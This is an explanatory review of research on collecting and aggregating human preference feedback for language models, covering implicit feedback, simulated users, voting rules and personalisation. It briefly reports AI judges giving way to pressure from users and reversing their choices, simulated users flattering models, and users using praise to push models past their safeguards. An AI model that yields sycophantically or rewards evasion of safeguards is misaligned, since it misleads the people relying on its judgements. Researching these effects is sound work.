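To test whether a preference from a live conversation is stable, the collector has to store the message and replies and show them to the participant again later. A changed judgement isn't always an error, because the participant may have discovered in the meantime that the advice didn't work. Reversing the order of the replies the second time also tests whether people favour one side of the screen. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs in reversed order and added pairs of identical replies as an attention check. Participants gave 46 of 48 identical pairs the top score for similarity, and their repeated ratings were highly consistent. But they were rating similarity, which is probably easier to judge consistently than preference.

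A collector can also test stability by wording the same question in two ways, such as "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If each participant sees only one version, this takes careful writing but no extra judgements. Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would not be a fair test, because it adds a second requirement. Neither repeating nor rewording a question will reveal a lack of measurement invariance.

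Without a "no preference" option, people with no view have to invent an answer. But people differ in how readily they use the option. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When both people picked a side, they agreed well. Prolific likewise found that a participant's past answers helped predict whether they would declare a tie, but not which model they would choose. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, perhaps because they had overlooked real differences.

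A participant may record a tie because they had no view, or because they compared the replies carefully and found them equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. Offering this option alongside an "equally good" button lets a developer train on real ties and leave out answers from people who had no view.

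## Can behaviour or simulated users replace ratings?

Repeated and extra questions make ratings more reliable but also more expensive. PRISM-X paid its participants about £5,500 for roughly 2,120 four-way comparisons, or about £2.60 per comparison. Users of a deployed chatbot aren't paid, but few rate replies. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites research reporting that 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and evidence that asking for ratings too often makes users less satisfied.

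Collectors have tried replacing ratings with implicit feedback, which means inferring preferences from what users do anyway, and with simulated users, which are language models playing the participant.

### Follow-up messages as feedback

Someone who asks a chatbot for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis has shown, without rating anything, that the first chart was incomplete. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort such follow-up messages using a scheme from earlier research. A message can contain praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback:

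- rephrasing the request to get a better reply;
- pointing out an error without correcting it;
- pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it;
- asking for information that the reply left out.

The researchers labelled 34 WildChat conversations in full, and the second message contained feedback in 30 of them. Praise was rare. Jin and colleagues at Meta found less feedback when they used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages. Of the messages after the first, about 55% were new requests, 36% retried the earlier request with feedback, 7% repeated it without adding anything, and under 2% were praise.

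The two studies define feedback differently, so a substantial rewording can count as a new request in Meta's scheme but as negative feedback in the other. The 34 conversations were also unusually long, with about five follow-up messages each, and feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Jin and colleagues classed 83% of messages after the fifth turn as another attempt with feedback.

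Praise is rare and also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they found users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused. Some users were trying to break a model's safeguards and used praise to encourage it. A developer who rewards every praised reply would therefore reward some answers that should have been refusals.

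Sorting millions of messages also requires a program, which can misclassify them. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

### Two attempts to train on real conversations

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model learn. They took 20,000 requests whose replies had drawn criticism and had GPT-4o mini write better replies, once from the request alone and once with the original reply and the user's criticism included. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new replies. For comparison, they did the same with random requests.

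GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores of the models trained on WildChat conversations.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, fresh replies | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
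| Criticised requests, fresh replies | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised requests, replies that used the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, the one that used the criticism gave the best results on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. A simpler method, which makes praised replies more probable and criticised ones less so, left Vicuna's performance almost unchanged on MT-Bench and slightly worse on WildBench.

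The way the researchers built the training data may explain this pattern. The improved reply answers the user's first message but includes things the user asked for only in the second. A model that imitates it learns to guess at unstated wishes, which can help when a request is vague but hurt when it is precise. On conversations from early Chatbot Arena, a reward model given only the first message preferred the reply that used the criticism 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the criticism.

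Jin and colleagues got better results from WildChat with Llama 3.1 8B. Their main method had four steps:

1. Find messages in which the user tries again and gives feedback.
2. Have Llama rewrite its earlier reply using that feedback.
3. Discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, along with other low-quality examples.
4. Train with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original, given a short summary of that user's tastes drawn from their past conversations.

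OpenAI's o3 then compared the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 users. Training raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%, or to 46.3% when Llama rewrote its replies without seeing the feedback. So about 6 of the 20 points gained came from what users had said, and the rest from other parts of the procedure. In a smaller test, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to ordinary Llama's 72.6% of the time.

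A second method covered requests without a useful follow-up. Llama wrote 64 replies to each, and a reward model given the summary of the user's tastes picked the best and worst for training. The resulting model won 51.3% of comparisons, against 47.9% for one trained with a reward model that used no information about the user.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for reply length, Meta's model won 35.2% of comparisons after training on rewrites that used the feedback and 34.7% after training on rewrites that didn't. In both studies, then, the content of feedback did little or nothing to improve results on general tests with demanding questions. It helped Meta's model mainly in conversations from WildChat users, where the judge also considered each user's tastes.

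Filtering also matters. In Meta's study, the rewrites improved results by 23.4 points with quality filtering and by only 2.5 points without it. Liu and colleagues did not filter in this way, and they trained only on good replies, whereas DPO also learns from rejected ones. But Meta's filter depends on a reward model, so the method still needs existing preference feedback.

The Meta data may also contain complaints that don't fit the replies they follow, because users were reacting to ChatGPT's replies, which the researchers replaced with Llama's to avoid training on another company's output. To find out how much filtering explains, a researcher could apply Meta's filter to the other study's data and run the same WildBench test.

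### Mouse and eye movements

People also react to replies without sending a second message. Chang and colleagues had 59 paid participants ask models about topics of their choice while software recorded their mouse movements and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. The participants also chose the better reply in 695 side-by-side comparisons, and the researchers tried to predict these choices.

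Programs that saw only the text correctly predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. It reached 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. Participants tended to spend longer on the reply they preferred and to read more of it. The mouse followed the eyes closely on long replies, which participants had to scroll through, but only weakly on short ones.

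The 64% may be too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they then tested the classifier on. When they kept every measurement, accuracy was 61%.

They also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' replies on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised scores by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.12 for text-based predictions and 0.11 for the participants' actual choices. The predictions included a confidence level that the training method used, and the choices did not, so this difference doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than choices.

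This approach reduces the need for ratings but doesn't remove it, because the classifier learned from people's explicit choices. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it can score a new reply only after somebody has read it.

### How well behaviour matched preference in PRISM-X

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared participants' behaviour with their explicit preferences among four models. They recorded which model each person wrote to first after reading the opening replies, and how much the person wrote to each one. The model favoured by these signals matched the person's explicit favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

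Combining data on all participants' behaviour gave a clearer result, but still did not reveal some differences that appeared in the ratings. Participants were slightly more likely to write first to the model trained on their own feedback than to the ordinary model, and they wrote more to it. Behaviour did not distinguish the ordinary model from the one trained on everyone's feedback, which participants clearly preferred, or from the one given a description of the participant, which they liked less.

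One reason may be that people can write more either because the conversation is going well or because the last answer was wrong. The instructions may also have made behaviour more similar across models, since participants had to talk to each one enough to form an opinion. On a real service, someone who dislikes a model can leave, which could make behaviour more informative than it was here.

### Consent

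A person who moves a slider knows they are giving feedback, but someone who corrects a chatbot or scrolls through a reply may not realise that a company could use that behaviour to train a model.

Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM-X participants how they felt about six ways of tailoring a model to them. Methods that use deliberate answers, such as ratings and written preferences, averaged 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 52.5. Participants were least comfortable with methods that use physical responses and psychological traits. They saw chat history as useful but felt that using it gave them less control. These participants had twice agreed to let researchers record their conversations, so the wider public may be more wary.

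WildChat's users received free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. Permission to share a conversation does not obviously cover a profile of the writer's tastes, like those in Meta's study. Training on private conversations may also leak personal information, as Liu and colleagues warn. Chang and colleagues obtained consent and stored no video, but they fear their results will encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without asking. People feel differently about each signal, so collectors have good reason to ask separately for permission to use messages, profiles and movement data.

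Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know that a model will learn from it. That would produce more data, but some users might complain strategically to steer the model.

### GPT-4o in place of PRISM-X's participants

Simulated users avoid most of these consent problems, unless developers build them from real people's profiles. Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its instructions included the person's demographic details, wishes for an ideal AI and description of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o read and ranked the person's four conversations. In the other, it received the same topic instruction as the person, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

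The researchers compared the results with 1,855 rankings from 497 people. The last column assumes that there were no ties.

| Source of the ranking | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Named the person's favourite | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% | 56% |
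| The person's own slider scores | – | 68.8% | 79% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% | 50% |

The high correlations are based on only four models, and the version with a correlation of 0.99 ranked the top two in the wrong order. Still, GPT-4o reliably separated the two models people preferred from the other two.

A simulation can get the overall order right while knowing almost nothing about individuals. In PRISM-X's opening turn, people chose the four models 31.8%, 28.5%, 22.0% and 17.7% of the time. A program that picked each person's favourite at random in these proportions would reproduce the overall result. It would be right about a given person with probability

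0.318² + 0.285² + 0.220² + 0.177² ≈ 0.26

Always guessing the most popular model would correctly predict the opening choice 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o did about as well after its own conversations, although it was predicting the final ranking instead. This is poor support for using simulated users to test whether a model suits a particular person.

The comparison with people's 69% self-consistency is somewhat unfair to the second version. A person's ranking and slider scores were about the same conversations, but GPT-4o had held different ones. A real person who talked to the same four models again might also change their favourite, but Kirk and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

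Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the order in which it read the conversations. People ranked the model in each screen position best 23% to 29% of the time, but when GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed model best in 7.2%. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but a developer who always listed the same model first could mistake it for the best.

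### How simulated conversations differ

The conversations simulated with GPT-4o also differed in topic from the real ones, clustering around familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only real participants raised UK immigration or events too recent for GPT-4o's training data, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk. The difference in variety between real and simulated conversations was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where the simulated ones were much alike.

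However, topics don't seem to explain the poor predictions, since the results were similar in a third version where GPT-4o began with the participant's real opening message.

An AI grader rated the manner of the messages from 1 to 10. Simulated users scored 3.41 for flattering or agreeing with the model, and people scored 1.18. Simulated users also sought a social relationship with the model more often. The largest gap was in naturalness, where people scored 7.28 and GPT-4o scored 2.27. People wrote short, informal messages with mistakes, while GPT-4o wrote polished ones and often repeated details from the profile it was given.

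These habits made the models' replies more flattering, specific and opinionated than those real people received. In conversations with real people, a more flattering message from either side predicted a more flattering response from the other, whereas a more flattering message from a simulated user predicted a less flattering reply from the model. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss conversations in which a person and a model increasingly flatter each other.

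GPT-4o shared some of people's preferences. Both were more likely to rank a conversation first if it was longer, more specific or more flattering. Simulated users can therefore help developers find such common biases, if the developers shuffle the order of the models. Kirk and colleagues also recommend starting some simulated conversations from current news and matching the way people write.

### Judges told that they made the opposite choice

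Language models can also judge replies without simulating a particular person. Wu tested whether such judges detect a false statement about their own choice. Each of fifteen models compared 200 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset and gave reasons for its choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the reply it had actually rejected, and asked it to explain why that reply was stronger.

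Nine models accepted the false statement no more than 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time, more often when their original preference was weak. Human participants had missed 91% of swaps, but the models had an easier test because their original answer and both replies were still in their input, whereas people saw only the swapped reply.

Some models accepted the false statement more often when they gave no written reasons. When Wu had the models give only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models' rates also rose significantly. Six models still caught the false statement nearly every time.

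Almost all of the models gave way under open pressure. Wu correctly stated what each model had chosen, said that the other reply was much better and suggested that it reconsider. Among the 13 models tested this way, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Wu offered no argument that would have made the change reasonable. In ordinary use nobody argues with a judge about its choice, so the main lesson is to keep any hint of the expected answer out of its instructions.

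### Newer simulators

Much stronger models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, now exist, but they are not necessarily much better at imitating people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks with an AI service agent, then had 31 models play the same customers. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o scored 71.2.

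The simulated customers gave too much information at the start and rarely showed frustration, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Their ratings were also too generous, with GPT-5.1's overall scores too high by 18% of the rating scale. The human participants were acting out assigned roles, so customers with real problems might differ from the simulators even more.

Kirk and colleagues point out that newer methods train models specifically to simulate people. Four such models in Zhou and colleagues' test scored between 46.9 and 67.2, all below GPT-4o, though most of them were small. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes another limit of this kind of test: the simulated customer receives a goal and cannot decline it. A real customer can leave or decide not to buy.

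The most recent evidence concerns disagreement. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found places in WildChat where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's stated view, then had newer models write the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant had said, excluding cases with no reply.

| Writer of the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
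|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more when the assistant challenged them. As simulated users, Claude Sonnet and Opus also objected more when challenged, but far too often overall. GPT-6 Luna objected equally often whether or not the assistant challenged it. The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, in which real users objected at rates similar to their overall rates.

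Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a view that an AI judge considered wrong, Luna disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. Luna often argued against the view of the person it was supposed to be playing. In one conversation, a user believed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated their argument, but Luna explained why it was mistaken.

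Showing Luna examples of real users' messages brought its overall rate of objections closer to theirs, but it still objected about as often after endorsements as after challenges. Huang also told it to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then corrected its own supposed views less often but kept disputing challenges that the judge considered wrong.

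GPT-4o was too agreeable in PRISM-X, whereas most of these newer models objected too much. The situations differ, since Huang selected moments when the assistant took a clear position. Even so, a developer can't assume that a correction for one simulator will work for another. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) suggests a cheaper way to check. GPT-5.4 mini scored how closely simulated users resembled the originals, and the researchers themselves labelled 100 pairs of simulations that the model had scored differently. They agreed with its ranking on 80.5% of pairs whose scores differed by one point, and 97.4% of those that differed by at least three.

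None of these newer tests compares a simulated user's favourite with a real person's, as PRISM-X did. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese planning conversations, where an AI judge used a person's past ratings to predict new ones. Wang and colleagues tried stronger judges on a subset of 20 people. With GPT-5.4 mini, the correlation with the real scores reached 0.42, but it was barely better than a much smaller model at spotting replies that dissatisfied the person (F1 scores of 0.416 and 0.405). Without the person's past ratings, the smaller model's F1 score was 0.046, so even this substitute depends on people having rated replies before. Wang and colleagues recommend using the AI judge to narrow down a list of models before people try them.

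## Should the feedback serve each person or a whole population?

How many ratings a developer needs from each person depends on what the developer plans to build. Fitting a model to one person takes many ratings linked to that person by an identifier. Anthropic's 2022 dataset doesn't link its comparisons to the people who made them, so nobody can use it this way. PRISM does link them, with a median of 19 comparisons per person. Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to hold more than three times as many per person.

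A developer building one model for everyone needs only a few judgements per person, but has to decide who "everyone" is and sample from that population. A developer writing principles for a model needs people to state their preferences, because a choice between two replies doesn't include a general rule. PRISM has some data for each of these aims: ratings linked to participants' profiles, samples matched to two national censuses, and participants' own instructions for an ideal AI.

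### Three groups and three models

Suppose 100 people compare three models that differ only in how much they write. Model A is brief, B is moderate and C is detailed.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | A | B | C |
| 35 people | C | B | A |
| 25 people | B | C | A |

A wins if only first choices count, although 60 people rank it last. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so B wins with 125 points, against 95 for C and 80 for A. Instant runoff removes B, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its supporters' votes to their second choice. C then beats A by 60 to 40.

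Developers who train on everyone's choices together also apply a rule for combining them, usually without naming it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda scores, provided it has enough comparisons of every pair and can give each reply its own score. The model's best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted share of wins, averaged over its opponents, equal to its real share. In the example, B wins 62.5% of its comparisons on average, C 47.5% and A 40%, so B gets the highest score. If developers first reduce each pair to its majority verdict, as some do, training instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents a reply beats by a majority.

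The Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. The rule is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 55% of people prefer reply X to reply Y, and the developer adds a copy of Y with a typing error. X still wins 55% of its comparisons, but Y's average rises from 45% to 72.5% because everyone prefers Y to the faulty copy, so Y now ranks first. Language models often write several versions of one answer, so this can happen unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that are similar to others, though the developer still has to decide what counts as similar.

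Real reward models can depart from the Borda count because they score all replies with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a trained model can therefore score one reply below another even when everybody prefers the first.

### PRISM's random walk

Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's models with a rule related to PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages. In this rule, an imaginary walker starts at one model and repeatedly picks an opponent at random. The walker moves to the opponent with a probability equal to the opponent's share of wins against the current model, and otherwise stays put. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

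In the example above, a walker at A picks B half the time and then moves with probability 0.60, so the chance of moving from A to B in one step is 0.30. Calculating the other moves the same way shows that, in the long run, the walker spends 46% of the time at B, 29% at C and 25% at A. A win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one because the walker is at the strong model more often.

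Kirk and colleagues applied the rule to 6,669 opening turns from 1,246 participants, with equal numbers of each conversation type. This rule uses the slider scores only to decide which of two models won or whether they tied. When they simulated small groups choosing for everyone, they instead used average scores and shares of first choices. Each rule suits its own question, but a claim that a model is "the best in PRISM" is incomplete without the rule used to rank the models.

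### The case for choosing the rule openly

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose the rule for combining people's feedback deliberately and publicly. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, shows that no rule is neutral. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. He proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options using only people's views of those two, it must follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. Any fairer rule has to give up at least one of these requirements. Most give up the one about pairs, which is why adding a near-copy of one option can change the result.

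Conitzer and colleagues propose adding a step to training in which a published formula combines several people's rankings of the replies to one message. The reward model then learns from the combined ranking. This requires several people to judge the same replies, which happens for some prompts in Community Alignment but almost never in PRISM. They also suggest predicting how a representative group would rate each reply and combining the predictions. That would require fewer replies to be judged by more than one person, but the results would depend on how accurate the predictions are for each group.

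The choice of rule also affects whether people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two participants rate a reply 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. An honest 3 gives an average of 5, but the third participant can lower the average to 4 by entering 0. The median is 6 either way, so using it removes the incentive.

Sometimes the majority has no consistent ranking. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, 12 of 23 voters prefer P to Q, 13 prefer Q to R, and 15 prefer R to P. The Borda count picks R, instant runoff picks P, and a method that ignores the narrowest majority picks Q. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no single option or other lottery would beat it on average. For these 23 voters, the probabilities are 64% for Q, 27% for P and 9% for R. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes,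 the method's worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction is close to the best possible with anonymous comparisons. A drawback is that two people who ask the same contested question may get opposing answers.

Some rules for combining people's preferences require more than one judgement from each person. Suppose one reply is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal. A developer who cares about broad approval could instead multiply people's values. With one person from each half, the first reply scores 4 and the second scores 3. But one comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from an even split. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. Developers therefore have a reason to keep identifiers that link each person's comparisons,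 even if they don't want to build personal models.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that choosing the rule openly would make models fairer and more widely accepted, but they do not test this. Still, people cannot object to a rule they don't know about, and publishing it takes little effort.

### Principles in place of ratings

A developer can also ask the public for rules instead of ratings. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model revises its own replies to fit written principles. A model prompted with the principles then picks the better of two replies, and the reward model learns from those choices. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, this direct link between written text and behaviour made public input practical.

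Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for public deliberation, to vote on existing rules or add their own. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe how they used the results to train a model, which they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public in this way.

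OpenAI started with ratings and used them to work out rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. As in Community Alignment, three replies reflected different opinions and the fourth was an ordinary one. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

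People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% partly depends on which model did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so the model could agree with people even where a written rule was vague. For example, readers could differ on how to apply the rule that models should fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum".

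Researchers and an automated system then used the participants' feedback to propose changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

The main advantage of principles is that people can read and criticise them, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues, whereas nobody can read a reward model. Principles also cover situations that no participant has rated. But someone still has to decide which principles to include and which comes first when two conflict, so principles don't remove the problem of aggregation. PRISM also reports a weak link between stated and contextual preferences, which suggests that the principles people endorse may not predict well which replies they will prefer.

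Combining individual and population feedback may work better than using either alone. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people to state their criteria for judging replies to contested prompts. Scores based on these criteria predicted held-out rankings, and the criteria show why a crowd preferred a reply.

### Fitting a model to each person

Conitzer and colleagues compare choosing a model to choosing a restaurant as a group. If people disagree strongly, they can split up instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes. Similarly, a developer could train one model for each country, or collect feedback first and then group people by their answers. PRISM-X tested the most individualized version of this idea, in which each person gets their own adjustment to a shared model.

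Kirk and colleagues used P-DPO, a method Li, Lipton and Leqi proposed in 2024. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. P-DPO places ten extra lists in front of the user's message, which together form the user's vector. Training sets the numbers in these lists, which need not match any words. To avoid learning every number separately for each person, P-DPO builds each vector as a weighted mixture of shared components, and only the weights differ between people.

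Training changes the vectors and the model together. Let L(v) be the ordinary DPO loss for one pair of replies when the model in training has the vector v in front of the message. The reference copy receives no vector. The full loss for that pair mixes two versions of L:

loss = α × L(the person's own vector) + (1 − α) × L(a generic vector)

Training would use only the personal term if α were 1 and only the shared term if α were 0. The shared term lets the model learn tastes people have in common. It also produces a generic vector for users who have never given feedback.

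The pooled model also started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same PRISM feedback, using ordinary DPO, which ignores who made each choice. The base and prompted models received no further training. The prompted model was a Llama with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its instructions described the participant. Some descriptions contained only demographic details, and others added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's PRISM answers and conversations.

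### The blind test

Participants did not know which model was which. The table shows how often they preferred each model's opening reply and how each compared with the base model after the whole conversation.

| Model | Preferred opening reply | Slider score against base | Weekly price against base | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
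| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

The pooled model alone achieved about three quarters of the personal model's gain in slider score. In the opening turn, the difference between the two was just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

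Length explains much of the rest of the table. The odds that a participant would choose a first reply were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters. If that relationship is causal, the pooled model's extra 49 characters would raise its odds against the base model to about 1.25, close to the 1.31 that Kirk and colleagues measured. The prompted model's shorter replies would lower its odds to about 0.82, close to the measured 0.80. When the researchers adjusted for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. Length can't explain the small gap between the personal and pooled models, because their first replies were equally long.

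The poor result for prompting applies to a weak version of it. Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not try to optimise the instructions. They expect prompting to work better in commercial chatbots, which also personalise by adding facts about the user to the instructions but use much stronger models. PRISM-X does show that a learned vector can take up little space in the model's input. It took up the space of 10 tokens (pieces of text), compared with an average of 175 for the demographic description and 581 for the fuller profile. The personal model scored 65 out of 100 on the slider, compared with 59 for the fuller profile and 52 for the demographic description.

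### Why did personal data add so little?

One explanation is that people mostly want the same things. Kirk and colleagues had expected that training on people with conflicting wishes might produce a model that suited nobody well, but it didn't. Another explanation is that the pooled model was already somewhat personalized. People who ask about religion may want a different style from people who ask for recipes, and a model can learn this from the messages without knowing who wrote them. Participants who returned to their old subjects would then have received replies shaped partly by their own feedback.

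The data may also have been too limited. Most people had made only a few dozen judgements, two years earlier, and PRISM's replies may have differed too little in the values they expressed to reveal some individual tastes.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, examined both PRISM and Community Alignment for individual tastes. They represented each reply by its embedding from an existing reward model and split each person's reward into two parts:

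score for person u = embedding · (shared direction + deviation for person u)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Setting every deviation to zero gives everyone the same reward model, so the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

On 200 Community Alignment participants with a median of 225 pairs each, the existing reward model predicted about 64% of held-out choices and the new one about 67%. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for people with at least 250 pairs. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to somebody else. For 60 people the model had not seen, predictions were 1.2 points less accurate with a deviation learned from five pairs than with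 the shared direction.

The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with conflicting preferences. On one test, each user's own direction was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. They also planted two opposed preferences in PRISM's data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. But two opposed groups are much easier to detect than a thousand people whose preferences differ slightly. They acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form that the embeddings don't capture.

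Their work also casts doubt on some earlier successes. When they reran a published method, LoRe, they found that its code stored preferred replies as plain text and rejected ones with stray brackets and quotation marks, so a model could spot the preferred reply from its formatting. Once they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

PRISM-X and this analysis are compatible if individual tastes have a real but small effect. The personal model's advantage over the pooled one was so small that a test of right and wrong predictions could easily miss it. It is also possible that the advantage did not come from personal information, since the two models were trained differently and may have differed in other ways. A stricter experiment would give some participants the personal model with a stranger's vector, the live equivalent of Eldagla and colleagues' comparison.

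### Which kinds of personalisation did people accept?

PRISM-X's participants found personalisation more acceptable when it used their deliberate answers than when it inferred their preferences. The acceptability scores combined ratings of usefulness, comfort and sense of control. These three ratings were correlated, but the gap between the two approaches was larger for comfort and control than for usefulness.

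People found written preferences and ratings of replies the most acceptable sources for personalisation. The personal model learned from ratings, so it used one of these sources. But people who accept ratings as a source may not accept the resulting profile, because they can't check what its ten lists of numbers imply about them, whereas they can read and edit a written preference.

Participants may also not recognise personalisation. In 79.4% of trials, they named the same opening reply as their favourite and as the one that felt most personal, so some may have called a reply "personal" because they liked it.

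### Limits on personalisation

Halpern and colleagues note the worry that a model fitted to each user will narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs. In the PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues question whether every preference is a legitimate target for training. A preference can conflict with the person's own interests, as when someone wants a humanlike model despite evidence of harm. It can also conflict with other people's preferences, as when one participant wants a model that takes sides in political arguments and another wants neutrality.

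Defenders of individual autonomy reply that adults are entitled to judge their own interests. A developer who overrides a user's preference replaces the user's judgement with the company's or a majority's. A single shared model doesn't avoid this problem, since even with PRISM's most popular model, more than half of Americans would not get their favourite. The default isn't neutral either, because the models that Zhang and colleagues tested consistently leaned towards the same values.

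Much of the disagreement is about who might be harmed when a model does what a user prefers. If someone wants short answers, nobody else is affected, and there is little reason to refuse. If someone wants persuasive political messages to send to thousands of strangers, the strangers' interests matter too. Cases are harder when the user may be harmed later, for instance by coming to depend on a model for company. The argument from autonomy is then stronger if the user understood the risk and could change the setting.

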